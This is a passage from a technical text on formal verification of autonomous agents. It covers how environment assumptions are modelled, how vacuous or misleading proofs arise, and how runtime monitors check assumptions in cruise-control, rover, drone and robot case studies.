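AutoSOUP checks C code, not agents, and only part of an agent's environment is code. For the rover whose camera mast is reported open and closed at once, a similar tool could examine the software that adds and removes the two percepts, and might show that it briefly supplies both. But the mast and its switches have no calling code to examine, so the tool could not determine whether a switch can stick.

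The Bandera Environment Generator also uses surrounding code, but it builds the environment model before the check instead of responding to failures. Tkachuk, Dwyer and Păsăreanu designed it for Java programs and describe it in *Automated Environment Generation for Software Model Checking*. An engineer selects the classes to check, and the tool analyses the methods of the other classes to find which data in the selected classes each one can change. It then replaces each method with a simpler one that may or may not make those changes. For example, a method that removes a user from a mailing list might mark the user as unregistered only if it finds the name. The simplified version may or may not mark the user as unregistered, regardless of whether the name is on the list.

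The simplified methods over-approximate the real ones, so they support the environment premise without a separate check of each assumption. However, they can cause spurious counterexamples.

Tkachuk and colleagues used the generator on a program of more than 3,600 lines that teaches pilots to use the autopilot of an MD-11 airliner. They wanted to find situations in which the pilot misunderstands what the autopilot is doing. An earlier team had spent about six months building an environment model by hand, and it was inconsistent with the real code. The generator built one in less than four minutes, and the check then found a sequence of pilot actions that could cause such a misunderstanding.

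The generator could extract a model of the graphics software from its code, but not a model of the pilot. The researchers wrote the pilot's behaviour by hand as a pattern of actions. For example, the pilot raises the target altitude between one and ten times before pulling a knob. The model's accuracy therefore still depended on the researchers' judgement of what pilots do.

### Assumptions that a running system can monitor

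When there is no code to consult, a system may still be able to check an assumption as it operates. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) develops the recommendation by Seshia and colleagues to look for the weakest assumption that the system can monitor efficiently. The designer analyses the system and its sensors to find the environments in which the system works correctly, and derives the assumption from them. Ideally, monitoring takes the same time and memory however long the system has been running. The assumption must also fail early enough for the system to act before it violates its requirement.

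A weakest assumption in the ordinary sense can fail both conditions. It may refer to something no sensor measures, such as another driver's intentions, or it may stop holding only when a collision is already unavoidable.

Seshia describes a driverless car travelling at 20 metres per second past a line of slower cars in the next lane. It needs 2 seconds and 40 metres to stop. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars are up to 2 metres wide, so a car in the middle of the next lane has to move 1 metre sideways to cause a collision. The assumption for the nearest car is that its sideways speed stays below 1 metre per second. For the second car, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, because it has more time to drift across before the driverless car reaches it. The other three cars are beyond the braking distance and need no restriction yet.

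The car measures these speeds with lidar, a sensor that uses laser light, and rechecks the assumption every few milliseconds. If another car exceeds its limit, the driverless car can switch to a more cautious mode. The example assumes that the lidar is perfect and covers the whole scene. An object that the sensor does not detect would not appear in the assumption.

Seshia worked out this assumption by hand, but also describes an algorithm for simpler models. In one test, a car has to keep another car, B, in sight while a third car, C, may move between them. The road is divided into squares, and the algorithm builds a graph of all the ways the other cars could make the controller fail. It then looks for a set of moves whose removal would cut every path to failure at least a chosen number of steps before it happens. With this warning time set to one step, the algorithm excluded three combinations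 of moves that B and C could make from the starting position. If they make one of these moves, the controller alerts the human driver before it can lose sight of B.

An earlier warning generally requires a stronger assumption, because the algorithm has to exclude moves that might still turn out to be harmless. The driver gets more time to react but also more unnecessary alerts. The algorithm uses an explicit graph, which becomes impractical for large models, and it works only where engineers can sensibly divide the world into a finite number of positions. Seshia also identifies realistic sensor models as an important unsolved problem, though probably an easier one than modelling the environment, since there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

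## When an assumption is wrong and the proof still passes

The cruise control agent that passed P1 in the unconstrained environment can overrule its driver. It ignores the accelerator when it is not safe to speed up, and it brakes when "safe" disappears, even if the driver is trying to accelerate. To respect the principle that an autonomous vehicle should not override its driver, Ferrando and colleagues removed these restrictions and checked P1 again.

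The altered agent failed in the unconstrained environment. It obeys the driver, so it never brakes if the driver keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation. The model also allows runs in which the agent never receives "safe". The agent can then permanently believe neither that it is safe nor that it is braking, which P1 forbids.

The altered agent passed verification under the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. The driver then never presses the accelerator when "safe" is absent, so the agent is free to brake. But when the researchers ran the program in their motorway simulator, they could crash the car by accelerating in unsafe conditions.

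| Agent | Unconstrained environment | Driver accelerates only when safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original, which can overrule the driver | Passes P1 | Passes P1 |
| Altered, which obeys the driver | Fails P1 | Passes P1 |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the two agents equally safe. The assumption excludes the altered agent's failure as spurious, but the failure can happen whenever a driver accelerates at the wrong moment, without any impossible sensor reading. The violating run is in W, the runs that can happen in the world, but the assumption removed it from E, the runs in the model.

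The counterexample also revealed a conflict in the design. A car that always obeys its driver cannot guarantee that it will brake when conditions are unsafe, and changing the environment model will not resolve this. The engineers could let the agent brake against the driver's wishes, or weaken the requirement so that it does not apply while the driver is accelerating. Anyone who reads the weaker requirement can see what the car does not guarantee.

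The constrained proof correctly shows that the altered agent satisfies P1 if drivers never accelerate when doing so is unsafe. It would be a mistake to present this as a result about real roads, where a runtime monitor would report a violation of the assumption the first time a driver accelerated unsafely. The same assumption did no harm for the original agent, which satisfies P1 without it. Because an assumption that is harmless for one version of an agent can hide a fault in the next, engineers should repeat the unconstrained check whenever they change the agent.

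A constrained check can give a misleading pass because of four different faults:

- An assumption is false of the world, like the one about drivers.
- An assumption is true in normal use, but an attacker can violate it.
- The assumptions exclude every input.
- The environment model guarantees the property by itself, whatever the agent does.

### Assumptions that are false of the world

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs. The systems, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data on several servers. They are not autonomous agents, but their proofs also depend on assumptions about their surroundings, which are the network, the disks and the operating system. The researchers read the code and tested the systems while disturbing the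 network and the file system. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Connecting code: communication | 5 |
| Connecting code: disk operations | 3 |
| Connecting code: resource limits | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified program to the operating system. The researchers attribute all 11 bugs in this group to a mismatch between the verified code's assumptions about this layer and the layer's actual behavior. About two thirds of all the bugs therefore came from wrong assumptions about the environment, and 9 of these 11 made servers crash or hang.

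In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. These protocols are hard to implement correctly, and a year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The proofs seem to have worked well when their assumptions held. But the three verified systems were all research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to establish a general rate.

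One of the bugs shows how a false assumption can break a guarantee. Chapar is supposed to ensure that anyone who can see the effect of an event can also see its cause. The algorithm that it implements assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The researchers constructed this sequence:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
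2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers A's first message again, and a server applies it, which restores "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key, but "NA" under the first.

Client C can see the reply but not the request that caused it.

Some of the false assumptions were unstated. In Verdi, a server that had been offline and was more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the leading server when it tried to catch up. The crash happened because a function generated from verified code called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not cover memory use, so it implicitly relied on an unlimited stack.

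### Assumptions that an attacker can violate

An assumption about inputs may hold for every ordinary user but fail for an attacker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android audio driver. The paper's system, EVIDENT, sorts through the warnings that bug-finding tools produce. A language model writes the environment model, a small program called a harness that supplies the suspicious code with inputs and the objects it needs. An analyser called Frama-C/Eva then determines whether the reported error can occur in the harness.

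The driver copies values into a 16-element array. The first value it receives sets how many times the copying loop runs, and the driver rejects the request if it is greater than 16. In normal use, this value lies between 0 and 16. A language model could reasonably write that range into the harness, and Eva would then correctly show that the error cannot occur within that range.

But an attacker can send a negative number, which the driver accepts because it is not greater than 16. The driver then copies the number from a 64-bit variable to a 32-bit one, which keeps only the last 32 bits. This turns −(2³² − 17) into 17, and the loop writes one item past the end of the array. Human reviewers and an earlier filter based on a language model had missed this bug.

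Recording what ordinary programs send to the driver would not have exposed the problem, because every recorded value might lie between 0 and 16. Engineers have to decide who might supply the input before they can judge whether such an assumption is true. The same applies to an agent if outsiders can forge its percepts.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of such ranges on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. These are the results with the language model GPT-5.5:

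| How the harness sets numerical inputs | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| The language model chooses the values | 116 of 160 | 9 of 40 |
| Each input can take any value of its type | 99 of 160 | 1 of 40 |
| Any value of its type, with further checks on the harness | 102 of 160 | 0 of 40 |

Ranges that were too narrow hid eight of the nine bugs in the first row. Allowing any value revealed those eight but also produced 17 more false alarms. The second method in effect uses an unconstrained environment for the numerical inputs, though the language model still determines which objects exist and how they are connected. The further checks caught the mistake that hid the ninth bug.

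With the full system, 58 false alarms remained. In nine of them, the harness allowed inputs that the driver's real callers would have rejected. These nine are equivalent to spurious counterexamples, and an engineer could remove them by adding an assumption that the callers' code justifies.

### Assumptions that exclude every input

If the assumptions leave no runs in E, every requirement passes, including one that is false by definition. The drone assumption that a whole-number distance keeps shrinking forever has this effect.

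In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) studied how open-source projects use bounded model checking and found errors of this kind in software that people use. They searched public code, found 1,602 candidate repositories, and removed copies, tutorials and other unsuitable entries. From the remaining 457 projects they selected 24, favouring popular and mature ones from a range of fields. Twelve use CBMC, and twelve use Kani, a similar checker for Rust. Together the projects contain 2,005 verification artifacts, each a harness with its source files and settings.

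One researcher classified the requirements in three projects by hand. A language model then analysed the rest and flagged any specification that might not mean what its writer intended, and the researcher reviewed the flagged cases. The team also ran all the artifacts, with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory for each.

Specification errors were found in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of these still passed verification. In 24 harnesses, the mistake was in the requirement. For example, some were meant to compare a value with its earlier state but compared it with itself. The other 11 had mistakes in the conditions that select which inputs or checks a proof covers.

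One of those 11 is in x86_64, a Rust library for low-level work with processors. A harness there has to separate the inputs on which a function should panic (stop with an error) from those on which it should not. It does this with a condition of the following form, where A and B are two different addresses:

addr ≠ A or addr ≠ B

No address can equal both A and B, so this condition is always true. The proof that the function does not panic assumes the condition is false. This excludes every input, so the proof passed. If the programmer had written "and" instead of "or", the condition would have been false for A and for B, and the checker would have had two inputs to examine.

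The 35 harnesses are less than 2% of the sample, but the true number could be higher because the researcher reviewed only the cases the language model flagged. People wrote most of the code in the sample, and the researchers found signs of AI assistance in only 5.2% of the artifacts.

Assumptions can also contradict each other even when each looks reasonable on its own. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. The formal statement seemed faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language. A review of the proof then showed that two of its assumptions could not both be true, so any statement could be proved from them.

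A pass can also be vacuous when plenty of runs remain, as with the assumption that the rover's mast is never reported closed.

### Properties that the environment model guarantees

The environment model can also make a requirement true whatever the agent does. Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, in *Finding Environment Guarantees*, illustrate this with a traffic light controller. When a car trips a sensor in the road, the light must eventually turn green. If the environment model mistakenly never lets a car trip the sensor, every controller passes, including one that keeps the light red forever.

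An environment guarantee is a property that has the same truth value whatever component is placed in the environment. To test whether a requirement that must hold on all runs is an environment guarantee, the engineer deletes the component's rules, so that its outputs can change in any way at any time, and repeats the check. If the requirement still holds, the result did not depend on the component.

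The researchers applied this test to a published model of TCAS II, the system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The model has one part for the pilot's own aircraft, which they treated as the component, and one for the other aircraft, which they treated as the environment.

| Requirement | Full model | Own aircraft's rules deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The system never has a choice between different manoeuvres | Holds | Holds |
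| The advice never goes straight from climbing faster to descending faster | Holds | Holds |
| The advice stays the same if the other aircraft starts to descend before the system re-evaluates it | Holds | Holds |
| The rules for the strength of the manoeuvre never conflict | Holds | Does not hold |

Three of the four results therefore provided no evidence about the logic on the pilot's own aircraft. Chechik and colleagues concluded that the model was too simple, because the part representing the other aircraft determined the advice the pilot received. The third requirement held because the situation it describes cannot arise in the model. These are faults in a research model and do not show that the real system gives bad advice.

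The test is also fast. It took 4 to 6 seconds for each requirement, compared with 21 to 41 seconds for the full model, so engineers can run it before the main check. The researchers' more general method may be unable to decide requirements that also claim that certain runs are possible.

Even a true assumption can cause this fault. Suppose an engineer assumes that traffic always becomes safe again, however bad it gets. This is plausible for most roads. But P1 never requires the car to brake if "safe" keeps returning, so an agent with no plan for braking would pass.

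This fault overlaps with what the verification literature calls vacuity, but is not the same. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts that Beer and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that a formula can pass because its condition never becomes true, and that commercial model checkers now routinely test for this. These tests look for a part of the formula that doesn't affect the result. Chechik and colleagues note that such a part is not always a sign of an error. If a traffic light turns green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting, the condition about the car sensor has no effect, but the controller works. In TCAS II, a vacuity test flagged the fourth requirement, the only one that depended on the component.

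### Asking for a permitted run

Engineers can test for these faults in several ways. The simplest is to have the checker find one run that the assumptions allow. The engineer replaces the requirement with one that no run can satisfy, such as "false". The check should now fail, and its counterexample is a permitted run. If the check passes, the model contains no runs. This test would have exposed the error in x86_64.

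The tool described in *Beyond LLM Judge* tests the assumptions of a mathematical proof by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still goes through, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

A single run shows only that the assumptions are consistent. The altered cruise control agent would pass this test because its environment allows ordinary motorway driving. The audio driver with a value between 0 and 16 and the road on which it always becomes safe again would also pass.

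The engineer can learn more by asking for a particular kind of run. For the altered agent, they could check the requirement that the driver never accelerates while "safe" is absent:

□¬(B driver_accelerates ∧ ¬B safe)

A pass here would be a warning that the model leaves out drivers who accelerate in danger. But the engineer has to think of this situation before testing for it.

Coverage tools, which report the parts of a program that a check has reached, do some of this automatically, but their results need interpretation. Kolyakov and colleagues found 124 artifacts that covered less than half of the reachable code. Only eight of these stopped executing before they reached the assertions they were supposed to test. Most of the others used deliberately narrow scenarios or had misleading coverage figures. High coverage can be misleading too, because a check may reach every plan in an agent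 without supplying the combination of percepts that makes one of them fail.

### Planting a bug in the agent

An engineer can also damage the agent on purpose and repeat the check, which should now fail. If the engineer deletes the braking plan from the cruise control agent and P1 still passes, the environment may be guaranteeing P1 by itself. Chechik and colleagues use the extreme version of this test, deleting all of the component's rules.

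The choice of planted bug matters. Removing the original agent's power to overrule the driver produces the altered agent, which still passes P1 in the constrained environment. Planting this bug would have shown that the constrained check does not test how the agent handles a reckless driver. Deleting the whole braking plan instead would probably have made the check fail as expected, because "safe" can disappear while nobody is pressing the accelerator, and the engineer would have been wrongly reassured.

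Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that plants bugs automatically by disabling statements, changing conditions or preventing updates. They tried it on IronFleet, which has code to prevent a repeated request from being carried out twice. The proof still passed when they disabled this code, because the specification never required each request to be carried out only once. IronFleet's developers replied that they did not understand the guarantee to include this.

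When verification misses a bug, the cause may be a weak requirement rather than a bad assumption. To tell which, the engineer can run the faulty agent in the unconstrained environment. If it fails there, the assumptions had ruled out the cases that expose the bug. If it still passes, the requirement may be too weak, or the list of percepts may be incomplete.

Planting bugs automatically can be slow. To find changes that disabled the code but still passed verification, the tool needed on average 18 attempts for one IronFleet function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. The method also reveals only the weaknesses that the planted bugs exercise.

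Planting even a crude bug is useful because it also tests the verification tools. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified, even one that asserted "false". Fonseca and colleagues recommend routinely running checks that should fail, on the same machines used for the real verification.

### Dropping assumptions one at a time

The engineer can also remove one assumption and repeat the check. If the agent still passes, this requirement holds without that assumption, so the engineer can drop it and claim a stronger result. If the agent fails, the counterexample is a run that only this assumption excluded, and someone has to decide whether that run could really happen.

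Dropping the assumption about safe acceleration is the most direct of the three tests for the altered cruise control agent. The checker then returns a run with a reckless driver, but it cannot determine whether such drivers exist, and an engineer who is sure they don't will put the assumption back. Similarly, if the engineer drops the range of 0 to 16 for the audio driver, the analyser can reveal the negative number, but somebody still has to consider that an attacker might send it.

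Dropping one assumption at a time can miss a bug when assumptions overlap. In Ferrando and colleagues' earlier experiments, the assumption about the two pedals and the one about safe acceleration both exclude a driver who presses both pedals when it is unsafe to accelerate. If an agent had a bug that appeared only in that situation, the engineer would have to drop both assumptions at once to find it, because either one alone would still exclude the input.

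The Curiosity rover check uses nine assumptions, so there are 9 ways to drop one, 36 ways to drop two and 512 combinations in all. Checks of some combinations might never finish, since the check with all nine assumptions dropped ran out of memory.

An engineer also cannot drop an assumption that nobody wrote down. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a library function that can read outside its permitted memory, but only if a program calls it repeatedly on the same object. The harness makes a fixed sequence of calls that includes this function only once, so the proof does not cover the error. The assumption that programs call the function only once is not written anywhere in the harness. For an agent, a percept missing from the list has the same effect.

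### Testing the assumptions against the surroundings

None of these tests compares an assumption with the thing it describes. When the surroundings are software, a tool can make that comparison, as AutoSOUP does by examining a function's callers. Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, make a similar comparison for the functions a program calls. A language model replaces each called function with a simplified version, and a separate check tests whether that version allows everything the original can do. In their example, the original function can return a negative number for only one of its 65,536 possible inputs. A simplified version that omitted that case could hide a real violation.

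Fonseca and colleagues tested the connecting code in Verdi without the verified program. They wrote small applications to check what the verified program relied on, such as messages arriving intact and the log surviving a crash. Another tool duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false system errors. Their full set of tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs, including every bug in the connecting code except the one that exhausted the stack.

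These methods work because engineers can run the surrounding software and examine its code. They can't do either with a driver, and even a long series of road tests may not include a case where someone accelerates into danger.

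## Checking the assumptions while the agent runs

Engineers can't examine a driver the way they examine code, but a program in the car, called a runtime monitor, can compare what the driver does with what they assumed. Platzer's *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* justifies using a monitor on the grounds that verification results about a model apply only if the real system fits the model. Model checking covers every run of the model, and the monitor checks whether the current run is one of them.

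### One expression for the model and the monitor

Ferrando and colleagues use the same trace expression twice. Their compiler turns it into the Java code that supplies percepts during model checking. Once the agent has passed model checking, a Prolog program uses the expression as a monitor. The software that connects the agent to its sensors and motors notifies the monitor whenever it adds or removes a belief or carries out one of the agent's actions.

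At any moment, the monitor holds an expression τ that describes every sequence of events that may still follow. When an event e arrives, the monitor looks for a rule of the form:

τ —e→ τ′

If event e can take the current expression τ to a new expression τ′, the monitor accepts e and replaces τ with τ′. Otherwise, it reports an error and prints e and τ. The compiler joins the constraints with ∧, and τ₁ ∧ τ₂ accepts an event only if both parts accept it, so an event that violates even one constraint causes an error.

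### A driver who accelerates when it is unsafe

Suppose the monitor is checking the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and a journey begins like this:

| Event | Beliefs afterwards | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| "safe" arrives | "safe" | Accepts |
| "driver_accelerates" arrives | Both | Accepts |
| "driver_accelerates" disappears | "safe" | Accepts |
| "safe" disappears | Neither | Accepts |
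| "driver_accelerates" arrives | "driver_accelerates" | Rejects |

Before the last event, the part of the expression for this assumption is:

When₁ = (bel(safe) : When₂) ∨ ((not_bel(safe) : ε) ∨ (not_bel(driver_accelerates) : ε)) · When₁

The symbol ε stands for an empty sequence, and the dot joins sequences. The expression accepts "safe" arriving, which leads to the state When₂. It also accepts either belief disappearing, which changes nothing because neither is present. No branch begins with "driver_accelerates" arriving, so the monitor rejects that event. Ferrando and colleagues produced this error in their motorway simulator with the altered cruise control agent, which obeys its driver even when accelerating is dangerous. The monitor logged the violation as the unsafe acceleration happened.

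The monitor and the environment model can treat the same situation differently, even though both come from the same expression. The model supplies percepts in sets, but the monitor receives events one at a time. Suppose another car cuts in and the driver immediately lifts their foot off the accelerator. In the model, "safe" and "driver_accelerates" can disappear in the same step. On the road, the software has to remove one belief before the other, and if it removes "safe" first, the monitor reports a violation in a situation that the proof covers.

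An incomplete specification can also cause false alarms. The printed specification for the cruise control agent lists the actions "accelerate" and "brake", but not "maintain speed", which the agent performs when it reaches the limit. A monitor that followed this specification exactly would reject that action, even though the car's surroundings had not violated any assumption.

It is more serious if the monitor accepts a run that the model leaves out, because nobody then learns that the proof does not apply. The formula that Ferrando and colleagues printed in 2018 would have this effect. It rules out a driver who presses neither pedal, but the monitor's expression allows such a driver, so the agent could drive in conditions that the model checker had never examined without the monitor reporting a violation. Platzer addresses this problem with a provably correct method for deriving monitors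 from verified models.

### A mast that fails to open

The Curiosity rover specification assumes that ordering the mast to open causes the percept "mast open". Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail in their simulation, so that the percept never arrived. After the order, this part of the monitor's expression accepted only one event:

bel(mast(open))

The failure itself did not trigger an error, because a missing percept is not an event. The monitor reported the violation only when the rover gave its next order, to its wheels. If the rover had been waiting for the mast before doing anything else, it would have waited forever and the monitor would not have reported an error.

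The constraint can also cause a false alarm when the mast works. During its patrol, the program orders the mast to close and then immediately orders the arm to open. If the mast takes a few seconds to close, the order to the arm will reach the monitor before "mast closed" does, and the monitor will reject the order. To avoid this, the software has to hold back the second order until "mast closed" has arrived. A time limit would deal with both problems, since the monitor could allow other events while the mast moves and report an error if the percept had not arrived after, say, 30 seconds. EAASL has no time limits, but Ferrando and colleagues mention an extension of trace expressions that includes timing.

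### What monitoring costs

In the cruise control study, the monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds on average to intercept and check an event. In the rover study, where the expression was more complex and the simulation more computationally intensive, it took about 0.68 milliseconds. Neither figure grew over runs of about 500 events, and memory use was almost the same with and without the monitor. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the expressions in these studies never grow as the monitor rewrites them, so the work per event is bounded however long the system runs.

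The measurements come from a computer with a four-core 2.8 GHz processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The processor on a real rover may be much slower. The timing also starts when an event reaches the monitor, not when something goes wrong. For the mast, the delay before the rover's next order could be far longer than 0.68 milliseconds.

### What a violation means

After a violation, the system is in what Ferrando and colleagues call "an unverified state", because the proof covers the runs in the environment model (E) and the current run is no longer one of them. The violation may still be harmless. They point out that a driver who presses both pedals may violate an assumption without causing a crash, and they leave separating dangerous violations from harmless ones to later work.

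Engineers can do part of this in advance by dropping assumptions one at a time, because violating an assumption does not affect a requirement that the agent meets without it. A driver who accelerates dangerously therefore invalidates the proof of P1 for the altered cruise control agent, but not for the original.

The proof covers only runs that satisfy the assumptions from the beginning, so it still does not apply after the driver lifts their foot. By then, the agent may have a combination of beliefs and goals that the checker never explored. Restarting the agent in its initial state would solve this, if the car can operate briefly without it.

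### Responding in testing and after deployment

When the monitor detects a violation during testing, the engineers can revise the assumption, generate a new environment model, verify the agent again and continue testing. A rejected event proves that the system can produce a run that the assumptions exclude, which model checking could not establish. For example, if the cruise control agent reached the speed limit by itself on its first test drive, the monitor would show that the engineers were wrong to assume that the driver has to accelerate first.

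If an assumption fails after deployment, there is no time to repeat the verification. Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person, switching to a fail-safe system, or having the system reason about whether it is still safe. The best choice depends on which assumption has failed. For example, handing control to the driver makes little sense if the assumption failed because the driver is accelerating into danger.

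Some systems are designed to ignore their operators in an emergency. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and stops and waits for recovery when radiation passes a higher one. In both modes, it ignores operator commands so that nobody can override the safety measures. Stopping is a reasonable fail-safe for a slow indoor robot, but it could cause an accident on a motorway, and a drone cannot safely switch off its motors in flight.

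### Detecting a violation early enough

In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) tested whether a fail-safe response comes in time. Their simulated service robot assumes that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres per second. They used the model checker UPPAAL to verify that the robot is never moving when it collides with an obstacle; an obstacle may still run into the robot after it has stopped. While the robot drives, a monitor compares the obstacle's speed with the assumed limit. If the obstacle is too fast and within a chosen distance, called the reaction radius, the robot brakes.

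The robot calculates the distance it needs for braking as:

d = v·t + v_max·t + b

Here v is the robot's speed, t is its braking time, v_max is the assumed maximum speed of the obstacle, and b is a safety margin for delayed information. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes 2 seconds to stop. The table leaves out the safety margin and uses the obstacle's actual speed to calculate the distance needed.

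| Obstacle's speed | Distance needed | Reaction radius | Enough room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 2.4 m | 2 m | No, although the assumption holds |
| 0.5 m/s | 3 m | 2.5 m | No |
| 0.5 m/s | 3 m | 4 m | Yes, although the assumption is false |
| 1.5 m/s | 5 m | 4 m | No |

The simulation results followed this pattern. When the reaction radius was too small, the robot collided even with obstacles that kept to the limit. It also collided when the obstacles were too fast for a large radius. But with a suitable radius, it stopped in time for some obstacles that broke the limit, so the monitor kept it safe in more situations than the proof covered. The simulated robot could not change lanes, and Aniculaesei and colleagues translated the verified model into Python by hand without proving that the two matched.

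This monitor reacts only after an obstacle has exceeded the limit. Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017), in *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, measure how close an assumption is to failing. They used a model checker to test the high-level software of a surveillance drone, in a framework called Drona. The software plans a route as a series of straight lines between points. It assumes that the drone will stay inside an imaginary tube around each line and reach the next point within a set time:

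tube(ε) U[0, t] close(ε)

The drone must come within a distance ε of its target before time t runs out, and must stay within ε of the line until it does. This is an environment assumption because the low-level flight controller, though part of the drone, is outside the software being checked.

A wider tube makes the assumption more likely to hold but rules out routes between closely spaced obstacles. Desai and colleagues therefore used more than 1,000 simulated flights to estimate how ε and t depend on the distance and direction of travel. Their formula for ε gives a tube radius of about 1.7 metres for a level flight of 10 metres. If the drone is 1.5 metres from the line on that flight, the margin is about 0.2 metres. When the margin shrinks, the drone can take corrective action before the assumption fails.

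They flew the drone around a figure of eight 50 times in simulation, using its real flight-control software. On two of the flights, it left the tube or missed its time limit. An assumption learned from past flights can therefore fail under similar conditions, which is their reason for monitoring it. The model checker and the monitor caught different problems. The model checker found that the software allowed the drone to take off with a low battery, which the simulator had missed because it always started with a full one. The monitor detected flights that strayed from the planned route, which the model checker could not find because the assumption excluded them.

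*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) added an automatic response. Each untrusted controller has a slower, verified controller as a backup. At regular intervals, a decision module computes everywhere the drone could go during the next two intervals, whatever the untrusted controller does. If any of those places is unsafe, the backup takes over until the drone is far enough from danger, and then the untrusted controller regains control. The check treats the untrusted controller as an unconstrained environment, but only over those two intervals. *Programming Safe Robotics Systems* (Desai, Qadeer and Seshia) shows a flight in which control passes back and forth several times before the drone completes its mission.

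The backup makes the drone slower. A test route took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 14 seconds with both controllers and 24 seconds with the backup alone. The drone sometimes hit obstacles when it used only the untrusted controller. Longer intervals between decisions would slow the drone further, because the decision module would have to switch to the backup farther from obstacles.

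In 104 hours of simulated flight with SOTER, the backup took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, and the untrusted controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times, each time because the computer did not run the backup soon enough after the decision module switched to it. Desai and colleagues had proved that the drone would stay safe if each program ran on schedule. Their computer did not guarantee this, and they expect an operating system designed for strict timing to prevent such crashes. The proof also assumes that the drone's estimate of its position is accurate to within a certain error, and the case study leaves out wind and moving obstacles.

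### What a monitor cannot detect

A monitor that receives only percepts cannot check whether they are true. If the cruise control sensors miss a car ahead, the agent continues to believe "safe", and the monitor accepts the driver's acceleration. If the switch that reports an open mast is stuck, the monitor accepts "mast open" while the mast is still down. Checking the sensors requires another source of information, such as a second sensor.

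A monitor also cannot refute the assumption that every movement of the rover eventually finishes, because it observes only a finite run. Ferrando and colleagues note that the correct verdict in such a case is "inconclusive", and they cite a version of temporal logic that has this as a third truth value. What a monitor can establish depends on the form of the assumption:

| Assumption | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
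|---|---|---|
| The driver never presses both pedals | No | Yes |
| The first movement eventually finishes | Yes | No |
| Every movement eventually finishes | No | No |
| Every movement finishes within a minute | No | Yes |

Adding a deadline, such as one minute, makes it possible to monitor the third assumption. A proof that relies on "eventually" remains valid as long as the rover meets the deadline, because a movement that finishes within a minute does eventually finish. But a movement that takes 61 seconds triggers an alarm even though the original assumption may still be true.

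No finite run can confirm that something never happens, so an assumption of this kind could still fail after a monitor has reported no violations. Suppose a car makes 1,000 trips without a violation. Even if the trips are independent and equally risky, this result is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a violation rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 trips. A new driver or a different road could raise the rate.

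### Keeping the safety argument up to date

Operators and regulators often rely on an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence such as proofs and test results supports claims about a system's safety. If a monitor detects that an assumption is false, any claim that depends on it loses its support, but the assurance case does not update automatically. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking each monitor to the claims that rely on its assumption. A violation would reopen those claims and attach the monitor's log. Other monitors would track a confidence score for each claim and reopen the claim if its score fell below a threshold, such as 0.95.

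Engineers would then classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. To decide what to do first, they would estimate the effort needed to renew the evidence for each claim. They could automatically repeat model checks that need little computation, while a person would review the more difficult cases. They would follow the same process after a software update, which can invalidate a proof even if the environment has not changed.

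Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the part that runs before deployment, and the runtime monitors are future work. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the nuclear inspection robot's formal requirements, their software repeats the probabilistic checks and rewrites the matching part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to add the links to future monitors by hand.

Automatic updates keep the argument consistent with the formulas, but the formulas may not express what the engineers meant. One requirement for the robot is that warning-level radiation always makes it enter its cautious mode. The printed formula is:

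P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

F means "eventually", rad = 1 means radiation is at the warning level, and sw = 1 means the robot is in cautious mode. The formula therefore requires that, with probability 1, the robot is in cautious mode at least once while radiation is at the warning level. A robot could satisfy this by responding to one warning and ignoring all the others. The formula could also fail for a robot that worked perfectly, if the robot might complete its patrol without meeting any radiation.

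## Environment models for agents built on language models

The cruise control agent has four percepts, so a model checker can try all 16 combinations. An agent built on a language model receives text instead. It acts by calling tools. The model writes a request, such as a database query or a command to edit a file, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a tool could return 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different results of 1,000 tokens each, so no check can supply every input.

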